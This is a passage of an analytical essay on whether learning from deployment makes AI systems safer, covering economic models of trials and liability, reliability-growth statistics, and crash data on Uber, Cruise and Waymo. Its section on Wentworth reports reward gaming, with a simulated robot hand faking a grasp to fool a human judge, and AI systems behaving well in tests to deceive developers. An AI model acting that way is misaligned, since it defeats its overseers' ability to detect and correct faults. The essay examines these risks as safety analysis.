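Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume that a trial with κ participants is certain to produce the information, where κ may be far smaller than the population. A smaller trial with n participants succeeds with probability (n/κ)^α, where α is less than 1. If α is one half, for example, a trial with a quarter of κ participants has an even chance of success.

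Suppose that in Gans's example a trial on 1% of the economy settles the question. With μ at 0.15, the expected loss in the first period falls from 0.5 to 0.005, and the plan is worth 0.76 instead of 0.265. It is still worth about 0.75 if the people in the trial can never stop using AI. If they can stop, a trial of this size is worthwhile for any μ below 0.91. So when a small trial is informative, the need to learn from use is a strong reason to run one, but it does not justify a general release.

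Whether a small trial is informative depends on the harm. If something goes wrong for one user in 100,000, a trial with 300,000 users, or 0.03% of a service with a billion, has a 95% chance of including at least one case. Somebody also has to recognise the case, which is much harder when a chatbot slowly makes a lonely person lonelier than when an AI agent deletes a company's files. To detect the increase in loneliness, the trial needs a comparison group, and probably many more people and more time. Effects on employment or elections may not show up until a large part of the population uses the technology, although a trial in a single town or school district might reveal some of them. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for part of this difficulty in their model, where short-run effects can differ from long-run ones and some uncertainty remains after every trial.

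Regulators already run supervised trials of this kind, called sandboxes. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers sandboxes most effective where live testing yields insights that are hard to get by other means. Developers also sometimes limit access voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

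### What firms gain and what society loses

Both models describe what a planner should do, but companies make most of these decisions. Suppose a firm in Gans's example receives the whole benefit and bears a fifth of the damage. Even with no prospect of learning, the firm profits from release whenever μ is below 0.50, whereas society gains only if μ is below 0.10.

Guerreiro and colleagues find the same gap in how firms test. The developer in their model counts its revenue and its own small exposure to the harm, and is more optimistic than the public. It skips trials that the planner would run, and when it runs one, it includes more people than the planner would. It may then keep selling a product that the planner would withdraw after seeing the same results. Competition makes this worse because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, as the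 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The report adds that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace. Many of the harms that Gans considers detectable only in use are of this kind.

The usual economic remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they cause. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that full liability would lead a developer to test and release exactly as society would want, provided the two agree about the risks and the developer can pay. Neither condition is safe to assume for frontier AI. A developer who puts μ at 0.02 will release a product that a regulator who puts it at 0.15 considers too risky, because the developer doesn't expect to pay. If the damage exceeds the firm's assets, other people bear the rest.

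A tax that the firm pays in advance can partly solve the second problem. To set it correctly, though, the regulator would need to know what the developer really believes about the risk, and developers would have a reason to feign pessimism to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer direct control, in which the regulator caps the number of users in a first stage and then approves or withdraws the product based on the results. This doesn't require knowing anyone's private beliefs. In the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, however, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) had concluded that approval or mandatory testing was insufficient, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap.

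*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) ranks the instruments very differently. Liability after the event does at least as well as a tax, which does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on research does worst. But in this model everyone holds the same beliefs about the harm, and a sufficiently advanced technology is worth using despite it. Gans accepts that the case for prohibition is stronger when the harm is too large for progress to outweigh. The two rankings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Liability suits moderate harms that a solvent firm takes seriously, while prior approval suits large or disputed harms.

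Taxes also have to differ between uses. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the right tax on a sector equals the expected damage that its firms ignore. A single rate for all sectors slows adoption everywhere but can't change which sectors adopt first. This matters if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is lower. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes further practical difficulties, including measuring the harm and keeping the taxed activity from moving elsewhere.

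Liability can also fail to increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a company whose model other firms build into their products. Making that company liable gives it a direct reason to invest in safety, but also reduces the profits that pay for the investment. In one version of the paper's economic model, the company raises its fees and nobody invests any more in safety than before. But removing liability altogether would not help. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), firms cut their spending on checking AI systems to the feasible minimum as their exposure to liability approaches zero.

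That finding is directly relevant to premise 2, because people learn about harm from deployment only if they look for it. A firm hears quickly about failures that annoy its customers, but it has much less reason to search for harm to people who will never buy anything from it, and may even prefer not to find any. Gans notes a similar problem between countries. Other countries can use what one country learns by adopting AI early, so each has a reason to let another go first.

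## Whether repeated deployment makes a system safe

Premise 3, that the lessons make later systems much safer, requires *convergence*, which means that repeated rounds of deployment and repair bring the rate of serious harm down to an acceptable level and keep it there. Convergence depends on several conditions, some of which are doubtful for systems that learn from data, so it can't be taken for granted even though airliners and ordinary cars became much safer over decades of use.

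### What convergence requires

Military engineers have studied the process closely, because new weapons tend to break down often. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for people who run weapons programmes, describes a loop of four steps. Engineers discover a way in which the system fails, report it, find its root cause and propose a correction, and then get the correction approved and carry it out. For the loop to converge, four things have to be true:

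- People notice the failures.
- Engineers can trace each failure to its cause.
- Repairs work, and don't create as many faults as they remove.
- The faults come from a population that stays the same while the repairs go on.

Developers often track something easier to count than harm, which makes failures harder to notice. Self-driving car companies, for example, have long reported "disengagements", when a human driver takes over from the software. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn against treating a falling disengagement rate as proof that a car is safer. Judging safety by this rate also gives companies a reason to lower it without making their cars safer.

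Repairs are also less complete than people tend to assume. In past military programmes, the average fix removed about 70% of a fault's failure rate, and engineers left some faults alone, for example in parts they had bought ready-made. The handbook derives a ceiling from these two facts. Let M be the average time between failures at the start, s the share of the initial failure rate that engineers try to fix, and d the average fraction that a fix removes. The longest average time between failures they can reach is then

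M / (1 − s × d)

If s is 95% and d is 70%, the ceiling is about three times M. This roughly matches past programmes, in which a mature system typically ran a little over three times as long between failures as the first version. In RAND's early-release scenario, by comparison, a car goes from 10% safer than a human driver to 90% safer, which is a ninefold fall in its death rate. Three is not a fixed limit, since software fixes may work better than hardware fixes and engineers can return to a fault that they only reduced the first time, but a ninefold improvement still needs a separate justification.

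A system's faults rarely stay the same. According to *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of these methods by a National Research Council expert panel, most reliability growth models assume that nothing changes between tests except the repairs. If engineers test a machine in the cold, fix what breaks and then test it in the heat, it may fail more often even though it has fewer faults. Adding new functions can also make it fail more often. A developer who releases a more capable AI model each time is adding functions and making repairs at once.

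Suppose updates and changes on the roads give a fleet of cars 200 new faults a year, and each fault causes one crash before engineers find and fix it. The fleet will settle at about 200 crashes a year, however diligent the engineers are. If only 70% of the fixes work, it will settle at about 286. A larger fleet spreads the crashes over more miles, which lowers the rate per mile but not the number of people hurt. To reduce that number, the company has to introduce fewer faults or find them before they cause a crash.

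### How slowly reliability grows

The best-known model of this process comes from J. T. Duane, who worked at General Electric in the early 1960s. According to SaRS's *Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter from Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, Duane used failure data from five types of system, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. When Duane plotted total failures against total testing time, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. In 1974 Crow turned this into a statistical model, in which the failure rate after testing time T is

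λ(T) = μβT^(β − 1)

The expected number of failures so far is μT^β, where μ sets the scale and β the speed of improvement. The system gets more reliable if β is less than 1 and less reliable if β is more than 1.

Suppose β is 0.5 and a fleet of cars fails once every 10,000 miles by the time it has driven a million miles.

| Miles driven so far | Failure rate by then | Failures so far |
|---|---|---|
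| 1 million | 1 per 10,000 miles | 200 |
| 100 million | 1 per 100,000 miles | 2,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 per million miles | 20,000 |

Each tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as many total miles and ten times as many failures. If β is 0.6, it takes 316 times as many miles and 32 times as many failures. Early gains come quickly because the most common faults show up first, and each causes many of the failures.

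A company can cover the miles sooner by putting more cars on the road, so the safer car arrives earlier and the speed-up is larger. But in this model, a larger fleet has the same 20,000 failures in fewer years.

A few years of steady improvement are weak evidence that a system will keep improving for the next ten. Under the power law, the failure rate never stops falling, so any level of safety is eventually within reach, but engineers shouldn't rely on that. The National Research Council's panel refused to support using such models for forecasts unless someone had validated them thoroughly, and it expected validation to show that they can't predict reliability "past the very near future". The panel also described weapons programmes in which reliability stalled well below its target while testers kept finding new kinds of failure.

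Zhao and colleagues were more careful when they fitted several growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They checked how well each model had forecast the data so far before trusting it, and corrected later forecasts for earlier errors. They concluded that the method could help a company plan its tests. The method forecasts disengagements, however, not crashes.

### Large numbers of rare faults

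Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that repeated deployment may stop making a system safer if the remaining faults are individually too rare to find but together cause too many failures to ignore. Statisticians call this a *heavy tail*, a distribution in which many different rare events together make up a large share of all failures. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of Koopman's position, warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process".

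Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives the example of a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The developer drives it a billion miles and then fixes everything that went wrong. If there are 100 different surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles, each turns up about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 different surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the car still meets about 1,000, but almost all of them are different, and together they are only 1% of those that exist. Even if the engineers fix them all, the car then averages 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

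Real faults presumably vary in frequency. Suppose a system has 100,000 faults, and the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The 100 most common faults then cause 43% of all failures, so removing them leaves 57% of the risk if all failures are equally harmful. Removing the 1,000 most common leaves 38%, and removing the 10,000 most common leaves 19%. Each further reduction of 19 points takes ten times as many repairs in total, and engineers have to wait much longer for each new fault to appear. If the rare faults are also the deadliest, even more of the risk remains.

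Both calculations assume that every fault needs its own repair. That may not hold for systems that learn from data, because retraining a car on a few thousand rainy drives might fix many faults that nobody has seen yet. The true shape of the distribution also still has to be measured, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the 2018 slides.

Koopman has since become more pessimistic about retraining. In his 2026 article *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he argues that many difficult situations are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car that has encountered plenty of people, poles and signs may still fail to distinguish a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign from a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. He adds that retraining on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it. He speculates that this happens because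 some companies now train one network to do the whole job of driving, which makes it hard to work out what data would correct one specific behavior.

A car with a heavy tail of rare faults isn't necessarily dangerous. In Koopman's example, a car with 100,000 kinds of surprise is as dangerous on the first day as a car with 100, but repairs improve it less. A car could have endless rare faults and still be much safer than a human driver if their combined risk is small, or if the car can detect its own uncertainty and slow down or call for help. Companies already employ remote assistants to provide that help. Koopman regards them as essential to safety, but points out that software tends to be overconfident in the situations where it should call them. He thinks catching enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

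### Why convergence is hard to see

Road deaths are so rare per mile that even a large improvement takes a long time to show. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) derives Kalra's figure of 275 million miles without a death from the 2013 rate for human drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. If miles are independent of one another, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. For cars exactly as deadly as human drivers, F is 0.0000000109. Kalra and Paddock looked for the distance at which such cars would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

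(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A company whose self-driving cars have driven 275 million miles without a death can claim with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers, because deadlier cars would have less than a 5% chance of such a record.

A 95% probability that the cars are no worse is a different standard, because it also depends on what one believed beforehand. Zhao and colleagues calculated the distance needed to reach it, using the most pessimistic assumptions that fit a stated prior belief. Someone already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles without a death, while someone 10% sure needs 476 million. Lab learning can supply much of the prior belief, for example by verifying a simple backup system that brings the car to a stop.

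Cars that are safer than human drivers often fail the 275-million-mile test. Cars with half the human death rate have only a 22% chance of passing, and cars with a tenth of it have a 74% chance. After a death, the company can't simply extend the test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that doing so raises the chance of approving a dangerous car above the stated 5%. A company that decides from the start to allow one death needs about 435 million miles, and a company that allows two deaths needs about 578 million.

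Estimating the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that getting within 20% of the true rate requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the injury rate is below a limit of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles takes only about 3.9 million miles if no injuries occur, although a real fleet will have some.

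### What a software update does to the evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the car stays the same for 275 million miles, but a company that learns by deployment keeps changing it. Using deployment to measure safety therefore conflicts with using it to improve safety. Zhao and colleagues note the case of a fatal crash, which is the most informative event in the record. If the company redesigns the car in response, the record may no longer apply to the car it is selling.

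In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) observes that every software update potentially invalidates earlier experience, and that updates may come weekly. Every change in the surroundings can also invalidate that experience. On a strict reading, the mileage count returns to zero with each update. A company that updated its cars once a month would need about 15,000 of them, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, to complete 275 million miles before the next update.

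The strict reading discards too much evidence, because most updates change only a small part of what a car does. But carrying over the old record can be too optimistic, even for an update that is surely an improvement. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that if an assessor uses beliefs about the old software as the starting point for judging the new, a test without failures can make the new software look more reliable than it is, even when it is certainly better than the old.

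Suppose a car's old software was equally likely to be flawless or to have a fault that causes a crash every 1,000 miles. Driving 10,000 miles without a crash would practically rule out the fault. Now suppose an update makes crashes from the fault, if it exists, a hundred times rarer. The new version is at least as safe in either case, but 10,000 miles without a crash are now only weak evidence against the fault, because a car that has it would usually complete them safely. The chance that the fault exists would still be about 48%, while an assessor who assumed the old crash rate would put it near zero. In general, repairs that make faults cause problems less often also make those faults harder to detect.

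Evidence from earlier deployment still has some value after conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car whose software stays the same while winter turns to summer. They suppose an assessor is 90% sure that summer driving is no more dangerous. Under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief and a few others, 1,000 winter driving situations without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence. The paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work.

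Airliners show how deployment can build confidence under better conditions. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before approval may provide only about a thousand flights, while a successful type of aircraft may make hundreds of millions over its lifetime. The tests can't justify confidence in all of those flights, but together with checks on how the software was built, they can justify confidence in a small fleet's first six months of service. If those months pass without a failure, they support confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for self-driving cars, in which the size of each stage depends on a cautious estimate of the chance of completing it without a failure.

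This is a good argument for staged release, in which access widens only as far as the previous step justifies. It gives much less support to releasing a system known to fail. In this account, service makes people more confident that the aircraft were already safe, rather than making the aircraft safer. The reasoning also requires a clean record and software that stays much the same.

### Failures that iteration may not fix

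All of this assumes that failures eventually become visible and that people can carry on afterwards. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), questions both assumptions in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Wentworth accepts that trying designs and fixing what goes wrong works well in most technical fields, and argues that if it also works for advanced AI, humanity will probably survive. Disasters that kill everyone will therefore mostly come from cases where this process fails, so Wentworth wants researchers to study those cases.

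Repeated deployment can fail to make a system safe if repairs hide problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers remove the messages, and the program fails silently. Wentworth fears the same from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate an AI system's behaviour and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hold itself in front of a ball so that it only appeared to the human judge to have grasped the ball. Each round of training may remove some real faults, but it also favours faults that the judges overlook.

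People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth's example is an AI-designed fusion generator that works perfectly. Nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, until someone realises that it can. Wentworth also cites leaded petrol, a real case in which the worst effects became clear only after decades of large-scale use. This case supports premise 2, since a short laboratory test would have missed the harm, but it also complicates the argument for early release, because a great many people had breathed in the lead before those effects were known.

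Some failures may also be too large to recover from. Wentworth mentions that AI capabilities might jump suddenly, so that developers have to get the next system right on the first try, and that a system might behave well during tests to deceive its developers. In a comment below the essay, Wentworth adds that people who act even once on malicious advice from an AI could lose the ability to correct later mistakes. For harm of this kind, convergence also requires that people survive each failure with enough control to repair the next version.

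Wentworth also worries that trial and error improves whatever people measure, a problem that better detection wouldn't remove. In an example Wentworth takes from the researcher Paul Christiano, people can learn by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Bob should vote for her.

The most substantial objection in the published discussion is that Wentworth sets up a false dichotomy between iteration that works and iteration that fails. The commenter argues that human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so it may move the world some way from failure toward success, though whether it moves far enough is an open question. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the visible problems anyway because their customers complain, so more research on human feedback adds nothing to the chance of survival. The commenter answered that early research may make the difference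 in cases of middling difficulty. Wentworth also believes that relying on iteration to align highly capable AI will fail with a probability close to 1. The commenter didn't think the essay's examples could justify anything like that confidence, and pointed out that Christiano, whom the essay quotes at length, considers the problem far less severe.

The commenter seems to be right about the dichotomy. People can also move a problem along the scale from worse to better, for instance by learning to inspect a model's internal workings so that hidden faults become visible enough to fix. Wentworth welcomes such work. But the scale doesn't help much with irreversible failures, where the average quality of the process matters less than whether it catches one particular fault in time. Wentworth's examples show how iteration can fail, but not how often it will. More modestly, they show that a developer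 who cites a falling number of reported problems as evidence of learning has to explain why the problems themselves, and not only the reports, are disappearing.

### A rule for stopping

A developer who can't promise that repeated deployment will make a system safe can still announce in advance what evidence would show that it isn't working, and withdraw the system if that evidence appears. The Department of Defense's handbook describes a statistical test that a weapon passes if it fails no more than a set number of times. The same calculation can set the number of injuries at which a company has to take its cars off the road.

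Suppose a fleet drives 13 million miles every three months. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about ten injuries over that distance. Chance alone will produce more than ten in many quarters, so the limit has to be higher. If injuries occur independently and the expected number is m, the chance of at least c injuries is

1 − Σ e^(−m) m^i / i!, with i running from 0 to c − 1

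If m is 10, the chance of 16 or more injuries in a quarter is 4.9%. Suppose the company must withdraw the fleet as soon as it reaches 16 in a quarter.

| Injury rate compared with human drivers | Expected injuries | Chance of withdrawal in a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 | Less than 0.01% |
| Equal | 10 | 4.9% |
| 50% higher | 15 | 43% |
| Twice as high | 20 | 84% |

The 4.9% false-alarm rate is the chance, in a single quarter, of withdrawing a fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers. Over five years, or 20 quarters, such a fleet would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the limit to 21 injuries reduces this five-year chance to about 3%, but then a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers has only a 44% chance of being withdrawn in any one quarter, and a 90% chance within a year. Each quarter of delay in withdrawing that fleet means about ten more injuries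 than human drivers would have caused. Somebody has to choose between these errors, and it is better to do so before seeing the injury counts.

The rule also has to cover updates. If the count restarted with each weekly update, even the fleet that is twice as dangerous would average only 1.5 injuries between updates and would almost never reach 16. The count should therefore carry over unless the company can show, through tests that don't involve the public, that the update removed the cause of the earlier injuries. The limit also has to grow with mileage, or a larger fleet would reach it just by driving more.

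The human injury rate used as the baseline needs to be chosen as carefully as the injury limit. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about 25% of injuries in ordinary crashes go unreported, which would put the true human rate at about 103 per 100 million miles. If the company reports every injury and human drivers don't, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers will average about 13 injuries per quarter, and its chance of a false alarm under the 16-injury rule will rise from 4.9% to about 27%.

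Deaths are too rare for a stopping rule based on counting them to work quickly, since human drivers cause ten deaths in about 917 million miles. Counting cases is useless for a harm that could happen only once, so a stopping rule for such a harm has to rely on warning signs, such as a dangerous ability that testers find in a model before its release. The developer has to decide beforehand which signs would be enough to stop.

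## What self-driving cars on public roads have cost and taught

Four American developers have put self-driving software on public roads with very different degrees of caution, so comparing them gives a rough test of premises 2 and 3. Uber tested its cars with paid staff at the wheel. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis and expanded quickly. Waymo tested for years before it opened a driverless service, then added cities gradually. Tesla sold its software to ordinary customers, who supervise it, and later started a taxi service.

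Most of the evidence comes from crash reports required by a federal rule. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Until June 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact, even a scraped bumper. For systems that need a human supervisor, the rule covers mainly crashes in which someone is hurt or a vehicle is towed. Companies write the reports themselves and don't have to say how far their cars drove.

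### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee at the wheel was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. The company suspended testing, resumed on a small scale that December with two people per car, and agreed in 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to a competitor.

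Uber's cars had driven perhaps 3 million test miles when one of them killed Herzberg during a test. Human drivers would cause about 0.03 deaths over that distance. A single death can't establish a rate, and Uber didn't drive enough afterwards to show whether the danger fell. But engineers hardly needed a public road to learn the lesson of her death. They can pull a dummy with a bicycle across a closed track, and use a camera inside the car to check whether the supervisor is watching. Herzberg died before the public had used the system at all, so testing with trained staff can also cause harm.

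Cruise's worst crash was harder to foresee. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. *Waymo has 7.1 million driverless miles* (Hawkins, 2023) reported that Cruise had paused operations and faced a possible $1.5 million fine for allegedly withholding video from regulators. Cruise recalled its 950 cars to change what the software does after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed public driverless rides, so the software change could not reduce the rate of harm.

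Cruise's other crashes were also a bad sign. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) searched federal reports for crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 41 by driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023, but couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise didn't publish the mileage they needed. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used state mileage records for San Francisco and put Cruise's crash rate above Waymo's, though over only about 750,000 Cruise miles.

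The backlash Kalra had feared came, but it fell on one company. Waymo's cars, meanwhile, drove about 9 million driverless miles in 2023 and about 40 million in 2024, judging by figures from Teoh and colleagues.

### How Waymo expanded

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, tested its cars with trained staff aboard for about a decade before opening a driverless service to the public. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports 63 crashes in 4.1 million of its test miles from 2015 to 2019. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators. When an operator took over to avoid trouble, engineers simulated what the car would have done by itself and counted simulated collisions along with real ones, so they could also learn from crashes the operators had prevented.

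Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and by November 2026 it was operating in 15 cities. It counted two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles (Waymo, 2023). Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company uses closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads as it expands.

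The best outside estimate of Waymo's safety comes from IIHS, although it relies on Waymo's own mileage data. From 2021 to 2024, driverless Waymo cars drove about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

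Waymo's own comparison with human drivers now covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer with an inflated airbag, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, regardless of fault. The published differences imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three crashes with a serious injury or death instead of 58. Treating the human figures as exact, a Poisson calculation gives 95% intervals of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious ones.

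| Crash type | Injury crashes expected of human drivers (Waymo's figures) | Waymo's injury crashes (its own figures) | All police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (IIHS, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, or side impact | 404 | 15 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
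| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The two sets of figures cover different periods and somewhat different crash categories. The IIHS estimates for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are each based on one to three Waymo crashes, too few to support a conclusion. Waymo's larger sample shows big reductions for all three groups.

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes, and usually the other driver hits the Waymo. In the IIHS sample of two-car crashes, 13 drivers ran into the back of a Waymo and two Waymos ran into the back of another car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found the same pattern across driverless operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times (interval 5 to 23) for every 100 times they were hit, whereas human drivers are on each side equally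 often.

No one died in the crashes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo says its cars still haven't driven far enough to compare their deaths separately with those of human drivers.

### How much depends on the baseline

Waymo reports that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. IIHS puts the reduction at about 76% for injury crashes and only 35% for all police-reportable crashes. The two sources differ more on the crash rate for human drivers than on the rate for Waymo's cars. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27.

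Both baselines are defensible. IIHS averages over the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs. Waymo weights the human rate towards the streets where its cars drive, and adds about 47% to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's method probably matches the driving better, but leaves more room for modelling error. Waymo does better than human drivers on either baseline, so the dispute is about how much better.

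Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since they have nobody inside to hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Waymo answers that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that inflate them have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

Empty miles also matter because they add traffic without taking anyone anywhere. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carry no passenger. If half its miles were empty everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger. That is still 64% below its human benchmark, which counts all miles driven. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because human taxi drivers also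 drive empty.

Insurance claims partly address Koopman and Widen's worry about newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

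### Whether Waymo got safer with use

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers has barely changed as the public has used its cars, although under the argument from learning it should have grown. A study by Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo reported 82% fewer at about 170 million miles and again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and the figure at 271 million is also 82%. Teoh and colleagues mention a 2017 study that found crash rates 64% lower in Google's early cars, which still had trained drivers.

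Waymo may still have learned from driving in public, even though these percentages don't show it. The early figure was uncertain, the method has since changed, and the company has moved into new areas, where holding the rate steady may itself take a good deal of learning. IIHS found that injury crashes fell from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 to 0.20 in 2024, though this is based on only about 14 crashes in total. The reduction in serious-injury crashes also looks better, having risen from 92% to 95% over the last 100 million miles. On Waymo's published rates, both percentages correspond to about three crashes, which would mean no new ones in that distance. That count could still rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

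Still, Waymo had most of its advantage over human drivers before large numbers of people used its cars. Even if the crash rate per mile stays the same, crashes increase as the fleet grows. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its rate per mile fell, and that most were minor.

Waymo's cars have done worse on freeways, which its comparisons leave out because it has driven too few freeway miles. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars after several had driven into closed construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The fault recurred on 5 November, when three Waymos entered a closed stretch of Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*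 (2026). Another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November because the incursions had continued "despite corrective actions" (Paoletto). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. It was the second halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

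Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault. The episode supports premise 2 in one respect, because years of testing had either missed the fault or led Waymo to think it was solved, and public service exposed it. But it also weakens premise 2, because a closed lane is an ordinary hazard that engineers can set up on a test track with a few cones. The episode clearly counts against premise 3, since Waymo noticed the failure, reported it and tried to repair it, and the cars repeated it within five months.

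Waymo's cars have hurt people elsewhere too. One struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened a case in 2026.

### Tesla with a driver watching

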